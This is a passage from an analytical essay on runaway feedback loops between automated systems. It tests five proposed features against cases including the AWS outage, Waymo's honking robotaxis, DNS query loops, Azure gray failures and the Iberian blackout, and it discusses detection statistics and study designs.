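The recovery then set off another interaction. New virtual machines came into service before their network settings had reached them, so they sometimes failed automatic health checks and sometimes passed. A failed check removed a machine from the DNS records, and the next successful one put it back. This switching increased the load on the health-check system and delayed the checks. The delays triggered an automatic transfer of traffic that took more capacity out of service. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and engineers ended it at 9:36 by turning off the automatic transfer. The whole disruption lasted until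 2:20 p.m., more than 14 hours after it began.

AWS could see every component, was answerable to its customers and could switch off any program. This did not stop the components from interfering with each other, but it let engineers intervene at whatever point they judged best, without asking another company to cooperate.

A single company is also less unified than it looks from outside. Reid and colleagues count a division or even a team as an organisation if it governs its own agents. The components in the AWS outage had been built to work independently, and the three Enactors were deliberately made independent as a safeguard. Whoever owns the whole company still has to make somebody responsible for how its parts interact.

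### What a common owner changes

Whether a loop can form depends on how the systems respond to each other. If one company had bought both bookshops and left the pricing programs alone, the loop gain would have been the same, and the honking robotaxis already had a common owner. A common owner has a better chance of finding a loop beforehand, because it can test the systems together. Reid and colleagues recommend this because agents that pass their individual tests can still fail together. But the owner has to think of the right test. AWS already tested its systems at scale, but it decided to add tests of how leases recover only after the outage.

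Ownership makes more difference to repair. The AWS lease failure lasted about three hours, the .nz loop 16 days and the .nl loop about six months, with interruptions. Urgency alone would explain much of the gap, since the AWS failure was disrupting customers' businesses while the .nz servers coped with the extra traffic. The effect of ownership is clearer in the kinds of repair each operator could make. AWS could change any part of the interaction. It disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct them, and it planned to limit how much capacity a failed health check can remove and to restrict new work according to the length of the queue. The .nz operators could correct two domains' records but had to leave the resolvers to Google.

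A loop with no common owner can be easier to fix when one company runs the systems that produce most of the traffic. One company ran the resolvers behind nearly all the .nz traffic, so a single repair removed nearly all of that risk. The old resolvers scattered across other networks caused less traffic, but their operators have to find and replace them one at a time.

Separate owners are also slower to learn from a failure. AWS could reconstruct its outage from its own records, and published the sequence of events with a list of changes. Each operator of authoritative servers had seen only its own surge. One had dealt with traffic from Google several years before the .nz event, and the European registry had its tenfold increase in 2019. The operators compared these experiences only after Moura and colleagues presented the flaw at a closed meeting of DNS operators in February 2021.

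## Detection by outsiders instead of operators

In the summer of 2024, people living beside a Waymo parking lot in San Francisco heard the robotaxis honking from the first nights, but the company took about two weeks to explain it. This case is the clearest support for the fifth proposed feature of runaway loops, that bystanders detect a loop before its operators do.

### The Waymo parking lot

Waymo's cars wait and recharge between rides in the lot at Second and Harrison streets. Landymore writes in *Confused Robotaxis Gather in Droves to Honk at Each Other All Night* that Waymo seems to have moved in shortly after it opened its service to everyone in the city. Baseball crowds had parked there before, and Randol White, who lives next door, told the Los Angeles Times that he had expected the robotaxis to be better neighbours.

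Waymo introduced the horn feature in January, according to Newser's *Waymo Says It's Stopped the Overnight Honking* (2024). On a street, a vehicle that reverses too close to a Waymo usually has a driver who can hear the horn and stop. In the lot, scores of driverless cars were reversing into tight spaces beside one another, so the conditions for a honk kept recurring.

The honking began on 28 July, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. It was often worst in the early morning, when few people want a taxi. One resident said he had woken more often in two weeks than in the previous twenty years.

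Neighbours complained online and through Waymo's support page. Sophia Tung, a software engineer who lives on the 13th floor of a nearby building, pointed two cameras at the lot and started a round-the-clock livestream on 5 August. White contacted Waymo but had received no answer when the Los Angeles Times reported on the noise on 12 August. Waymo told the newspaper that its cars "may briefly honk" in its lots, and that it had identified the cause and was working on a fix. White objected to the word "briefly" because the honking happened several times a day and at all hours.

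Waymo announced a software update on 13 August. The company said of the honking that it "didn't quite anticipate it would happen so often in our own parking lots" (Marcus, 2024, *San Francisco residents fed up with self-driving cars that won't stop honking*). That night several cars missed the lot, drove into a cul-de-sac beside Tung's building, got stuck behind one another and honked. Waymo said the update had silenced the lot but led to a jam in the street, and it installed a second fix the next day. Waymo also stopped its cars from using the cul-de-sac and held an ice cream party for the residents.

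The honking stopped for a couple of days, until so many cars returned at once that they queued in the road outside the lot. One of them reversed towards the others, and each car in turn honked and backed towards the one behind it, according to The Verge's *Waymo’s robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake*. Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore* dates the renewed honking to 4 a.m. on Saturday, 17 August, while The Verge's account implies Sunday.

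On Monday 19 August Vishay Nihalani, a Waymo director, apologised on Tung's livestream and said all the cars now had an update that solved the problem. This was the second patch according to Digital Trends, but would be the third by Newser's count. Residents told NBC Bay Area that the honking had stopped.

The Verge provides the most detailed evidence of how the cars affected one another, but it describes a queue. Like the column of cars with adaptive cruise control, a queue is closer to an open chain than to a loop. It becomes a loop only if the cars in front also react to those behind. That is more likely inside a crowded lot, where cars face in several directions and each must wait for others to move.

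It is unclear how Waymo itself learned of the problem. Residents say the company responded only after the livestreams and the press coverage. But it had identified the cause by 12 August, so its engineers must have started work before the Los Angeles Times published its story. They may have acted on the complaints or on the cars' own data.

### Why an operator's monitoring can miss a loop

Operators usually monitor whether each system does what its designers intended, and a Waymo that honks at a reversing car passes that test. If the company judged the feature by the number of low-speed collisions, a parking lot full of honking cars that never collided would have looked like a success.

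A loop can also look like healthy use, since more messages or lookups may mean that a service has become popular. Totals for a large system can hide a problem in one place. Suppose a fleet of taxis honks 5,000 times on an ordinary night, and the taxis in one parking lot add another 150. People beside the lot hear all 150 extra honks, but the fleet's total rises by only 3 per cent, which nobody would investigate.

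Some losses produce no record. A bookseller who asks $2 million for a textbook may lose sales but receives no error message or complaint. For a book that sells a few copies a year, a month without orders is normal.

An operator that monitors only its own costs and failures will also miss harm to others, such as the extra .nz traffic, even when every measurement is accurate.

### Gray failure

Engineers at large cloud companies have a similar problem with faults inside their own systems. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in which customers had trouble while Azure's automatic checks reported that everything was working. In the paper's model, an "app", which can be a program or a person, uses a system. Inside the system, an observer monitors its health and a reactor starts repairs when the observer finds a fault. A gray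 failure occurs when at least one app finds the system unhealthy but the observer finds it healthy, a disagreement called differential observability. Because the reactor depends on the observer, no repair begins while the users suffer.

In one incident, a virtual machine had lost most of its network connection, for example because of a faulty driver. Azure's manager program monitored the machine through heartbeats, regular signals that it was still running. These signals travelled through another program on the same physical computer, bypassing the broken connection. The heartbeats kept arriving, so Azure took no action until a customer reported the fault.

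In another runaway loop, customers' virtual machines in Azure were getting storage errors before the storage manager, the software that assigns new data to servers, received any sign of trouble. One server was running out of space, but a bug in its reports hid this, so the manager kept sending it data until it crashed. After restarting, the server appeared healthy, so the manager sent it more data and it crashed again. Eventually a failure detector registered the repeated restarts and took the server out of service. This reduced the total storage available and put more pressure on the remaining servers, pushing some of them into the same cycle, until the failure spread widely.

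Differential observability describes that loop exactly, but it fits others less well. The definition requires the person who sees the fault to be using the system. White had ridden in Waymo's taxis, but he complained as a neighbour, and one who had never ordered a taxi would have heard the same noise. With the .nz domains, the harmed party was providing a service to Google's resolvers, not using one. The idea still works if "app" includes anyone the system affects, but the remedy is then harder because an operator knows who its customers are and may not know who else is affected.

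Gray failures also begin with a fault, such as a bad driver or a network switch that drops packets, so an engineer who traces a customer's complaint will eventually find something to repair. An engineer at either bookseller would have found nothing to repair, because the program multiplied correctly. Azure's engineers had a milder version of this difficulty. When a storage or network problem crashed virtual machines, the teams in charge of different parts sometimes blamed one another because none had clear evidence of the cause.

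According to Huang and colleagues, a gray failure often gets worse until the system stops working, and then the observer detects it too. A loop that persists without growing may never reach that point. Left alone, the robotaxis could have honked every night for years without causing a failure that Waymo's checks would register. In a retry storm, by contrast, the server's operator can see at once that the server is overloaded, so operator and customers agree that something is wrong. The difficulty is working out that retries are keeping the overload going.

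### Who noticed each loop first

The table covers the cases with enough detail to identify who noticed the loop. The delay runs from the loop's estimated start.

| Case | First known to notice | Sign | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booksellers, 2011 | A biology laboratory that wanted the book | A price above $1 million | About six weeks, if the pricing rules never changed |
| Two European domains, 2019 | The registry whose servers received the queries | Ten times the usual traffic | Less than 16 hours |
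| Two .nz domains, 2020 | Probably the operators of the .nz servers | 50 per cent more traffic | Unknown, at most 16 days |
| One .nl domain, 2020 | Researchers searching for such faults | Records that pointed at each other | About six months |
| Waymo parking lot, 2024 | Neighbours | Noise at night | Probably one night |
| Azure storage, 2017 or earlier | Customers' virtual machines | Storage errors | Unknown |
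| AWS health checks, 2025 | AWS's monitoring, as far as AWS's account shows | Not stated | Roughly an hour and a half at most |

In the booksellers' and Waymo cases, people with no system in the loop noticed it first. The European registry is harder to classify because its own servers answered the queries, but the systems that multiplied them belonged to others. It noticed quickly because the traffic arrived at its servers. How soon someone notices seems to depend mainly on how the effect reaches them. Car horns wake people on the first night, while an absurd price goes unnoticed until someone looks up the book.

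In several other cases, the record doesn't show who noticed the loop. Reports of endless loops in telephone networks mention outages but not who discovered the loops. Researchers found the long exchanges between Wikipedia bots in old edit histories, which don't show whether the bots' operators already knew about them. The CISPA researchers knew of no attack that had used the server loops they found, so there may have been nothing for an operator to detect.

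### How often outsiders detect other kinds of trouble

A handful of cases can't show how often outsiders notice a runaway loop before its operators do. There are no comparable statistics for runaway loops, but there are larger samples of cloud service faults and security breaches.

The best cloud data come from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which used Microsoft's internal incident database for June 2020 to February 2024. It covered hundreds of thousands of incidents in services for generative AI (models that produce text or images) and an equal number in other cloud services. People reported 38.3 per cent of the generative AI incidents and 13.7 per cent of the others, and automatic monitors detected the rest. Those people included Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers, so customers were the first to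 report at most 13.7 per cent of incidents in the other services, and perhaps far fewer.

Chen and colleagues attribute the higher figure for generative AI to its novelty. Nearly half of the services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Generative AI services had about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors detected, compared with 74 for other services. Users often had to report wrong or useless answers, because a model can return a bad answer without producing an error. Runaway loops resemble those incidents because each message may be valid by itself. The higher figure may therefore be the better guide to loops between AI agents, though it comes from one company and doesn't count loops separately.

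*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a higher share for a narrower class of problem, failures in how organisations measure their AI systems. In 19 of 36 publicly documented incidents (53 per cent), no monitoring alert went off, and the problem was found through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Some of those audits and reviews may have been internal, so the share found by outsiders may be lower. The infrastructure failures in the sample were all discovered within minutes or hours, while one group of five incidents, none of which set off an alert, took months to discover.

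The latest annual figures on security breaches come from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers attacks the Google-owned security firm investigated in 2025. The affected organisation found the first evidence itself in 52 per cent of cases, up from 43 per cent in 2024. Outsiders alerted it first in the other 48 per cent. In 34 per cent of cases the outsider was a third party, such as another company or an agency, and in 14 per cent it was the attacker. Attackers who want a ransom have to announce themselves, and they were the first to tell the victim in 44 per cent of ransomware cases.

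Breaches are a poor guide to loops. Intruders try to stay hidden, and half of those in Mandiant's cases had been inside for two weeks or more before anyone detected them. Loops could be easier to detect because nobody is trying to hide them. But they could also be harder to detect, because companies spend heavily on detecting intruders and few probably look for loops at all. The sample is also limited to breaches serious enough for somebody to call in Mandiant.

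These figures show that detection by outsiders is common enough for an operator to plan for it, especially where the monitoring is new. They give no reason to think that outsiders usually notice a problem before the operator does.

### Why the known loops overstate outside detection

Collections of public cases overrepresent loops that outsiders found. If an engineer notices within ten minutes that two programs are answering each other and switches one off, the incident may never leave the company's records, whereas a loop that wakes a neighbourhood for two weeks produces complaints, videos and newspaper stories.

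The public record can greatly exaggerate the share of loops that outsiders find if those loops are more likely to become public. Suppose that 1,000 loops occur in a year and operators are the first to notice 900 of them. If 1 per cent of those 900 become public, the record gains 9 cases. If outsiders find the other 100 and 30 per cent of those become public, it gains 30 more. Outsiders would then account for 30 of the 39 known loops, or 77 per cent, although they found only 10 per cent of all loops. In general, the odds that outsiders found a publicly known loop equal the odds for all loops multiplied by the ratio of the outsiders' publicity rate to the operators'. Here the odds for all loops are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 30. Researchers need to know that ratio to calculate the true share from the public record.

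Studies of ordinary outages show that public records are selective in this way. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) compared failures that GitHub and AWS announced on their status pages with failures that users reported to an outage-tracking website. The two sources overlapped for major failures, including two of AWS's four, but had little in common when minor ones were included. Operators rarely publish every failure, according to the paper.

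*Evaluation Blindness* argues that its 53 per cent figure does not reflect a bias towards dramatic incidents, because the infrastructure failures in its sample, which should set off ordinary alerts, were all easy to detect. This supports how the paper classifies incidents but not how it selects them, because a measurement error that a team's own alert caught within an hour would seldom have become public.

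Public attention also affects which of the loops caught by operators get reported. AWS described its health-check loop in detail in its report on a long and very disruptive outage. If the same loop had caused little disruption, it might have gone unreported. So the public record tends to contain small, strange loops that bystanders found and very large ones that operators had to explain.

Microsoft's database largely avoids this problem because it includes incidents that never became public, but a complaint that nobody passes on never becomes an incident. A loop that nobody notices is missing from every source. The loop at the .nl domain might have gone unnoticed if researchers had not gone looking.

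### How operators could see more

An operator could monitor the exchange between systems as well as the systems themselves. Waymo owned both cars in every encounter in its lot, so it could in principle have matched each honk with the car that provoked it. Nihalani said there was no good reason for one Waymo to honk at another there, so the number of such honks should have been close to zero. An alert on that number would probably have gone off on the first night.

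When the systems have separate owners, each owner has less information, but one of them may still be able to see signs of a loop. A company that runs DNS resolvers can compare the queries it sends with the lookups it receives. An email system can count how many automatic replies it has sent to the same address. A bookseller could set an alert for any price that doubles within a week. At the rate the booksellers' loop raised prices, that alert would have gone off after three days, without any information about the other program.

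Huang and colleagues recommend several ways to narrow the gap between what a system's checks detect and what its users experience. Some gray failures become visible only when engineers combine observations from many components, because each component observes only part of the system. Engineers can also send test traffic through a system to estimate what users are getting, though too much of it would slow a system that is already struggling. A microphone at the edge of the lot might have served the same purpose for Waymo. Huang later developed Panorama, which analyses a system's source code to find places where one component can report on the health of another. Panorama can't be installed without access to that code, and two competing booksellers would not give each other that access.

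More alerts also mean more false ones. In Microsoft's generative AI services, 11.0 per cent of the incidents that monitors raised were false alarms, compared with 3.8 per cent in other services. One monitor described by Chen and colleagues raises an incident when more than 4 per cent of calls fail within an hour. A lower threshold would catch smaller problems but also interrupt engineers with more false alarms.

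In the generative AI services, reports from people were more reliable than the monitors, with a false alarm rate of 6.6 per cent, but they took longer to resolve. About 14 per cent went to the wrong team first or needed another team's help, compared with about 9 per cent of monitor reports. A monitor's report names the service concerned and often links to repair instructions, whereas a customer may know only that something doesn't work.

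A complaints channel can supply some of the missing detail. Waymo had a support page, but White told the Los Angeles Times that complaining felt like "yelling into the void". A form that asked for the place and time, and accepted a recording, would have let staff group related complaints. One complaint about a horn could have many causes, but a dozen from the same block at four in the morning point to the parking lot. The form would have to accept reports from people who had never used the service, and someone would have to pass them to engineers who could change the software.

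Tung's livestream provided much of this information. It recorded when the honking happened and showed many cars at once. She noticed that the noise got worse when the cars bunched up or queued in the street. After the first update quietened the lot but not the cul-de-sac, residents quickly reported where the cars were still honking.

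## How well the five features fit the recorded cases

Only the booksellers' price spiral clearly has all five proposed features. Six other cases fit less neatly when the same rules apply to all seven:

- Loop gain above one is present if a full round enlarged the quantity or the number of messages at some stage. It is absent if each message brought about one reply, and partial if only some pairs of systems amplified.
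- No effective bound is present if no limit ended the activity while anyone was observing it, and partial if a limit restrained only one part of the loop.
- Mutual invisibility is present if neither system had usable information that its input came from a system reacting to its own output. It is absent if either system had that information.
- No owner is present if no party could see both sides, was answerable and could stop the loop. It is absent if one party had all three powers, and partial if common rules gave them to different people.
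- Bystanders first is present if the first people known to notice ran none of the systems, and absent if an operator noticed first.

"Unknown" means the record is inconclusive. The Wikipedia row covers the two pairs of bots in which each bot reverted the other 41 times, and the AWS row covers the health-check loop during the recovery.

| Case | Gain above one | No effective bound | Mutual invisibility | No owner | Bystanders first |
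|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booksellers, 2011 | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Waymo parking lot, 2024 | Unknown | Present | Present | Absent | Present |
| Error-answering servers, 2024 | Partial | Present | Present | Present | Unknown |
| TsuNAME, two .nz domains, 2020 | Unknown | Partial | Present | Present | Absent |
| Wikipedia bots, longest exchanges | Absent | Unknown | Unknown | Partial | Unknown |
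| AWS health checks, 2025 | Unknown | Present | Unknown | Absent | Absent |
| *Agents of Chaos*, two agents told to keep replying, 2026 | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent | Unknown |

Some of these marks are debatable. Nobody reported how many new lookups each failed lookup of the .nz domains caused, so the gain over a full round is unknown. Google's resolvers stopped after about ten queries, but nothing limited the clients' retries. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher started the exchange on purpose, so nobody had to discover it.

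No feature is confirmed in all seven cases. The missing bound comes closest: it is present in five cases, partly present in one and absent in none. This support is weaker than it looks, because a loop that is stopped early by a limit doesn't run away and so doesn't appear in the table.

A gain above one is certain only for the booksellers and some of the server pairs. The Wikipedia bots and the two agents clearly did not have one, since each action brought one action in return. Every case that can be checked from the record meets a looser condition, that each round at least replaces the activity it uses up. But any exchange that lasts without new input from outside must meet that condition, so it does little to explain why some exchanges run away.

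The systems in a loop often cannot identify each other, but this is not a necessary feature, because the two agents could identify each other and still talked for an hour. Three of the loops had an owner and three did not. Bystanders were the first to notice two of the loops, and operators were the first to notice two others.

### Metastable outages in a public survey

A better check comes from cases collected for another purpose. Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports from cloud providers and smaller companies for *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, presented in July 2022. They kept those that described a temporary trigger, some process that multiplied the work, and poor performance that continued after the trigger had gone. They also looked for typical remedies, especially load shedding, which means deliberately refusing or slowing some requests.

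This left 21 incidents, four each at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure and nine elsewhere. The total in the paper's abstract is 22, presumably because it includes a failure at Twitter that the researchers describe from internal data. They estimate that metastable failures caused at least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade.

Engineers' mistakes and undetected bugs triggered about 45 per cent of the 21 incidents, and surges in load were a trigger in about 35 per cent. About 45 per cent had more than one trigger. The sustaining effects varied less, and retries kept more than half of the outages going. The paper lists 11 of these, and its table also lists retries for a twelfth, the AWS outage of December 2021. In other incidents, servers wasted their capacity handling errors or competing for access to the same data.

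Twitter's failure involved no retries. During a load test, a growing queue filled a service's memory, so the software that frees unused memory had to work harder. This slowed the service's other work, which made the queue grow further. Engineers cut the load three times, but the success rate stayed below its target for many minutes, until the service restarted.

In over 55 per cent of the 21 incidents, operators used load shedding to recover. Others restarted servers, added capacity or changed a policy, for example by switching off a feature. Engineers often began by repairing the trigger, but that was not enough. They also had trouble judging how much load to cut, because they did not fully understand the feedback. The recorded outages lasted from about ten minutes to more than three days.

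Huang and colleagues chose incidents because they showed a sustaining effect, so their sample can't confirm that feedback is common in outages generally. The sample is better evidence about ownership and detection, which played no part in the selection. The companies could usually cut the load on their own services, so most of these loops had an owner or something close to one. Some of the retrying clients may have belonged to customers, however. Automatic monitoring alerted operators in at least four incidents, and the researchers believe that most or all of the companies had such alerts. The fourth and fifth features are therefore absent from many of the best-documented outages.

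The survey gives less evidence about bounds, since it does not list the retry limit in each incident. It also contains only failures serious enough for a public report, and the researchers marked several of them as merely plausible for lack of detail.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. ENTSO-E, the association of European electricity transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, led by two people from unaffected operators, to find out why. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel concluded that many interacting factors caused rapid rises in voltage and a cascade of disconnecting power plants. The blackout was the first of this kind in Europe.

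The cascade depended on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Absorbing it lowers the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the electricity they generated, whatever the voltage was. Each plant had protective relays, automatic switches that disconnect it when the voltage gets too high. When a relay disconnected a plant, the plant stopped absorbing reactive power as well as supplying electricity, and the voltage rose for the remaining plants.

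Disconnections also raised the voltage by reducing the electricity carried on long high-voltage lines. Such a line supplies about the same reactive power whatever its load, but absorbs less when it carries little electricity. EPRG (2026), an energy policy research group at Cambridge, includes this effect in its slides as part of what it calls a vicious circle of generation trips.

Half an hour before the blackout, operators in Spain and France were dealing with oscillations, in which parts of the European grid swing against each other. They reduced exports to France and reconnected lines inside Spain. This damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, which stayed within its permitted range.

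From 12:32:00, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW in 48 seconds. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that this alone removed about 100 MVAr of reactive power absorption. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected 355 MW of generation that had been absorbing another 165 MVAr. According to the timeline in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and another 928 MW in five provinces a second later. By 12:33:19 the peninsula was losing synchronism with the rest of Europe, and at 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France disconnected.

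Albustami and Taha call this positive feedback, which is correct for the grid as a whole. Whether the blackout was a runaway loop depends on what counts as one system. Between individual relays, it was a one-way cascade, because a relay that has disconnected its plant no longer reacts to anything, so a disturbance cannot pass from one relay to another and back.

Groups of plants do meet the definition, because the plants in a group can disconnect at different times. Plants near Badajoz disconnected at 12:33:16, and a second later more disconnected in the same area and in Segovia, Huelva, Sevilla and Cáceres. Each group's disconnections raised the voltage for the plants still connected in the other groups. The blackout is therefore best treated as a runaway loop between groups of plants, though a short one that could continue only while some plants remained connected.

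A second loop may also have formed between different kinds of equipment. When grid frequency falls, automatic load shedding disconnects consumers to restore the balance between supply and demand. Here it also reduced the load on a grid whose voltage was already too high. Albustami and Taha include the disconnection of consumers and pumps among the changes that raised the voltage in the final minute. The loss of power plants could thus have caused consumers to be disconnected, which would have raised the voltage and disconnected more plants. This path can't explain how the cascade started, and *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) attributes the initial failures to voltage and the later ones to frequency.

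Judged by the same rules as the seven cases, the blackout has these features:

- The gain was probably above one. The three main disconnections grew from 355 to 727 to 928 MW, and the interval between them shrank from 19 seconds to about one. Other changes were raising the voltage at the same time, so those figures don't give an exact gain.
- Bounds existed but did not stop the loop, so this feature is partial. Load shedding worked as designed, but its designers had planned for a shortage of generation, not for excessive voltage.
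- Mutual invisibility was present. A relay reacts to the voltage at its own measuring point, with no information on whether another plant's disconnection has caused the rise.
- Lack of an owner is partial. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, managed the grid, but other companies owned the plants, and many relays had settings that diverged from the rules. Red Eléctrica also could not see most of the small solar installations.
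- Whether bystanders noticed first is unknown and hardly matters. Only 22 seconds passed between the Granada disconnection and the loss of synchronism.

Even an owner with complete information might have been too slow. Red Eléctrica could lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but staff had to switch them by hand. About 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and ENTSO-E found that manual switching was too slow to connect the rest in time. The panel did not say who was to blame, because national authorities decide liability.

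The blackout suggests a feature that the list of five leaves out, which is that a bound protecting one system can endanger the others. A relay is such a bound. When it disconnects a plant to protect it from high voltage, it exposes the remaining plants to higher voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that some relays in Spain disconnected plants below the voltage that the rules required them to withstand, and that some did so without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Spanish rules also allowed the main grid to reach 435 kV, the highest voltage at which older plants had to stay connected. This left so little room between normal operation and disconnection that one plant disconnecting could raise the voltage enough to disconnect the next.

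In other cases, too, the loop was sustained by a safeguard that worked well for one system at a time. AWS's health checks took machines out of service to protect customers, which overloaded the remaining machines. Waymo's horn prevented collisions, retries hide brief faults, and error messages help engineers find problems. The booksellers are an exception, since their pricing rules may have protected a profit margin but nothing else.

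### The $47,000 agent bill

The best-known story about a runaway loop between AI agents has the weakest evidence. A company reportedly used four agents for market research, and two of them kept asking each other for clarification for 11 days, and the bill came to $47,000.

ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) traces the story to GetOnStack, a company describing its own system. GetOnStack was developing a platform to prevent such failures, and ZenML notes that the account was promotional and lacked independent validation.

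The published versions of this story count as one source, because they all have the same figures and appear to descend from one post. Anhaia reports in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* that the story first appeared on the blogging site Medium and that the outlet Tech Startups picked it up in November 2025. The Medium post mentioned four agents, and Tech Startups added that their roles were research, analysis, verification and summary. Anhaia also says, without giving a source, that the verifying agent kept asking for clarification of "section 3.2". Data Party THU republished a summary in the first person as *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, so a reader could easily take it for another company's experience.

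The costs given for the four weeks ($127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400) add up to $25,658, which is $21,342 less than the headline figure. The same post describes other waste, including agents that loaded whole sets of documents for every request at $1,350 a day. Such losses might account for the difference, but none of the retellings explains it.

The dates also suggest that the loop may not have caused all of the spending. If it lasted 11 days and ended in the fourth week, it cannot have begun before the second half of the second week, yet the cost had already risen sevenfold between the first week and the second. Growing use of the system could explain part of that rise. The accounts differ on how the loop ended. ZenML writes that the team identified the runaway process and stopped it, while Anhaia writes that nobody knew anything was wrong until the monthly invoice arrived.

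The mechanism is believable because Hou and colleagues found public code that lets agents converse with no limit on turns. GetOnStack may well have had an expensive loop. But without an invoice, a log or a statement from the model provider, neither the $47,000 nor the 11 days is reliable enough for the table. Even if the story is accurate, it fits only some of the five features, because one team ran all four agents and could have stopped them at any time.

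### The missing comparison group

Every case in the table is there because it ran away or because researchers set out to show that it could. A proper test of the five features also needs interactions that did not run away. Without them, nobody can tell whether a feature contributes to runaway loops or is simply common among automated systems.

Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 pairs of programs run away in a year, and that 90 of those 100 have no bound. If 90,000 of the 100,000 pairs have no bound, the risk is one in a thousand with or without one. If only 50,000 have no bound, the risk is nine times as high without one. A collection of the 100 runaway loops would look the same in both situations.

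A few sources come close to comparing systems that can loop with similar ones that can't. Only about 10 per cent of the DNS servers that Pan and colleagues tested could take part in a loop. The rest also had many different operators and were probably no better able to recognise a server that was reacting to them. They showed no loop because of how they answered, or failed to answer, the test messages. This suggests that mutual invisibility and separate owners are not enough to produce a loop.

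The survey of metastable outages includes one near miss. A database cluster used by the company Ably suffered a large surge and a burst of retries in 2020, but it recovered by itself once the surge ended, so it was not a metastable failure by the researchers' definition. The cluster normally ran at only 10 to 30 per cent of its capacity. Its retries resembled those in longer outages, so the spare capacity probably explains the recovery.

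Spain may have many more near misses. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, describes frequent disconnections of plants and consumers because of high voltage before the blackout. Investigators could compare 28 April with the days when one disconnection led to no others. They would need records of relay settings, voltages inside the plants and the reserves available to lower the voltage. Even the official investigation lacked some of this information, and pv magazine reports that gaps in the data prevented the experts from finding the cause of some disconnections.

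Another weakness is that observers inferred many of the features without seeing inside the systems. Eisen worked out the booksellers' multipliers from their prices, which is strong evidence for the gain, but he had no access to the programs. The main evidence that neither program recognised the other is that each kept following its rule. It is circular to infer from a runaway loop that the programs could not recognise each other and then list that as a cause of the loop. The *Agents of Chaos* exchange shows the danger, because from outside it would look like two programs that could not recognise each other.

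To avoid this circularity, researchers would have to record the features before they knew the outcome. A platform that hosts the programs on both sides, such as an online marketplace or a cloud provider, could draw a random sample of connected programs and read their rules, limits and labels from the code and settings. It could then follow them for a year and count the runaway loops. Two people should mark the features independently, since careful readers could dispute some of the marks even in the seven rows above.

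If only one pair in a thousand runs away, the platform would have to examine 100,000 pairs to find about 100 loops. A smaller study could start with those 100 loops and match each with four pairs of the same kind, age and level of traffic that did not run away. The platform would then examine only 500 pairs, but it would need to have kept their settings from before any trouble began. For the fifth feature, it would also need internal records of small loops that engineers stopped within minutes.

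Experiments could separate the effects of features that usually occur together. An operator could give a randomly chosen half of its test systems a spending limit, or a label that identifies replies, and compare how often loops form and how long they last in each half. Power engineers already run similar tests in simulation. Albustami and Taha reproduced the Iberian mechanism in a model grid with 2,000 connection points and tested which single events led to further disconnections. Their method flagged every event that caused a second disconnection within the time a relay takes to act. On smaller model grids, whenever the method found that a fast adjustment of reactive power was feasible, the adjustment prevented the cascade.

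Ownership is harder to assign at random. Researchers could instead study services that were sold to another company, and compare how often loops formed and how long they lasted before and after the sale. The programs would have to stay the same throughout, because new software could also cause a difference.

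## Whether separate owners can rule out runaway loops

A study of services that changed hands could show how often loops form under separate owners, but not whether those owners could have prevented all of them. A general argument suggests that they could not:

1. Systems in a shared environment react to each other's outputs.
2. Each owner chooses its system's rule for its own ends, without knowing the other owners' rules.
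3. Rules that are safe alone can be unsafe together.
4. No owner can test every combination of rules.
5. Owners will therefore deploy some combinations that run away.

The booksellers' case fits every step of the argument. But one pair of programs isn't enough to establish a rule about automated systems in general, and each premise is open to objection.

### Shared environments and private rules

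Systems can share an environment without reacting to each other. The DNS servers that the CISPA researchers tested were all on the internet, but only about 10 per cent could take part in a loop. Designers can also weaken the reactions. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give air traffic control as an example. Its designers divided the airspace into sectors that barely affect one another, with strict procedures for handing an aircraft from one sector to the next. Aircraft also stay far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before it endangers anyone.

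Engineers call such a design loosely coupled. It is often less efficient, so Leveson and colleagues do not expect engineers to build everything this way. A bookseller who ignores rivals' prices can't get into a price spiral but may lose sales to sellers who track their rivals. The first premise therefore holds wherever owners gain enough from reacting.

Owners could also publish their rules, which would weaken the second premise. Internet companies have tried this. The internet consists of thousands of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell their neighbours which destinations they can reach. Each operator ranks the routes its neighbours offer, and its equipment uses the highest-ranked one available. The Internet Routing Registry is a public database for recording these policies.

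Gao and Rexford (2001), in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, explain why the registry does not solve the problem. Many operators may refuse to reveal their policies or fail to keep their entries up to date. Even with complete entries, checking whether the routes will settle is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast for every large case. And even if the policies pass the check, the routes could still fail to settle after a link breaks or a policy changes.

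### Three networks that never settle

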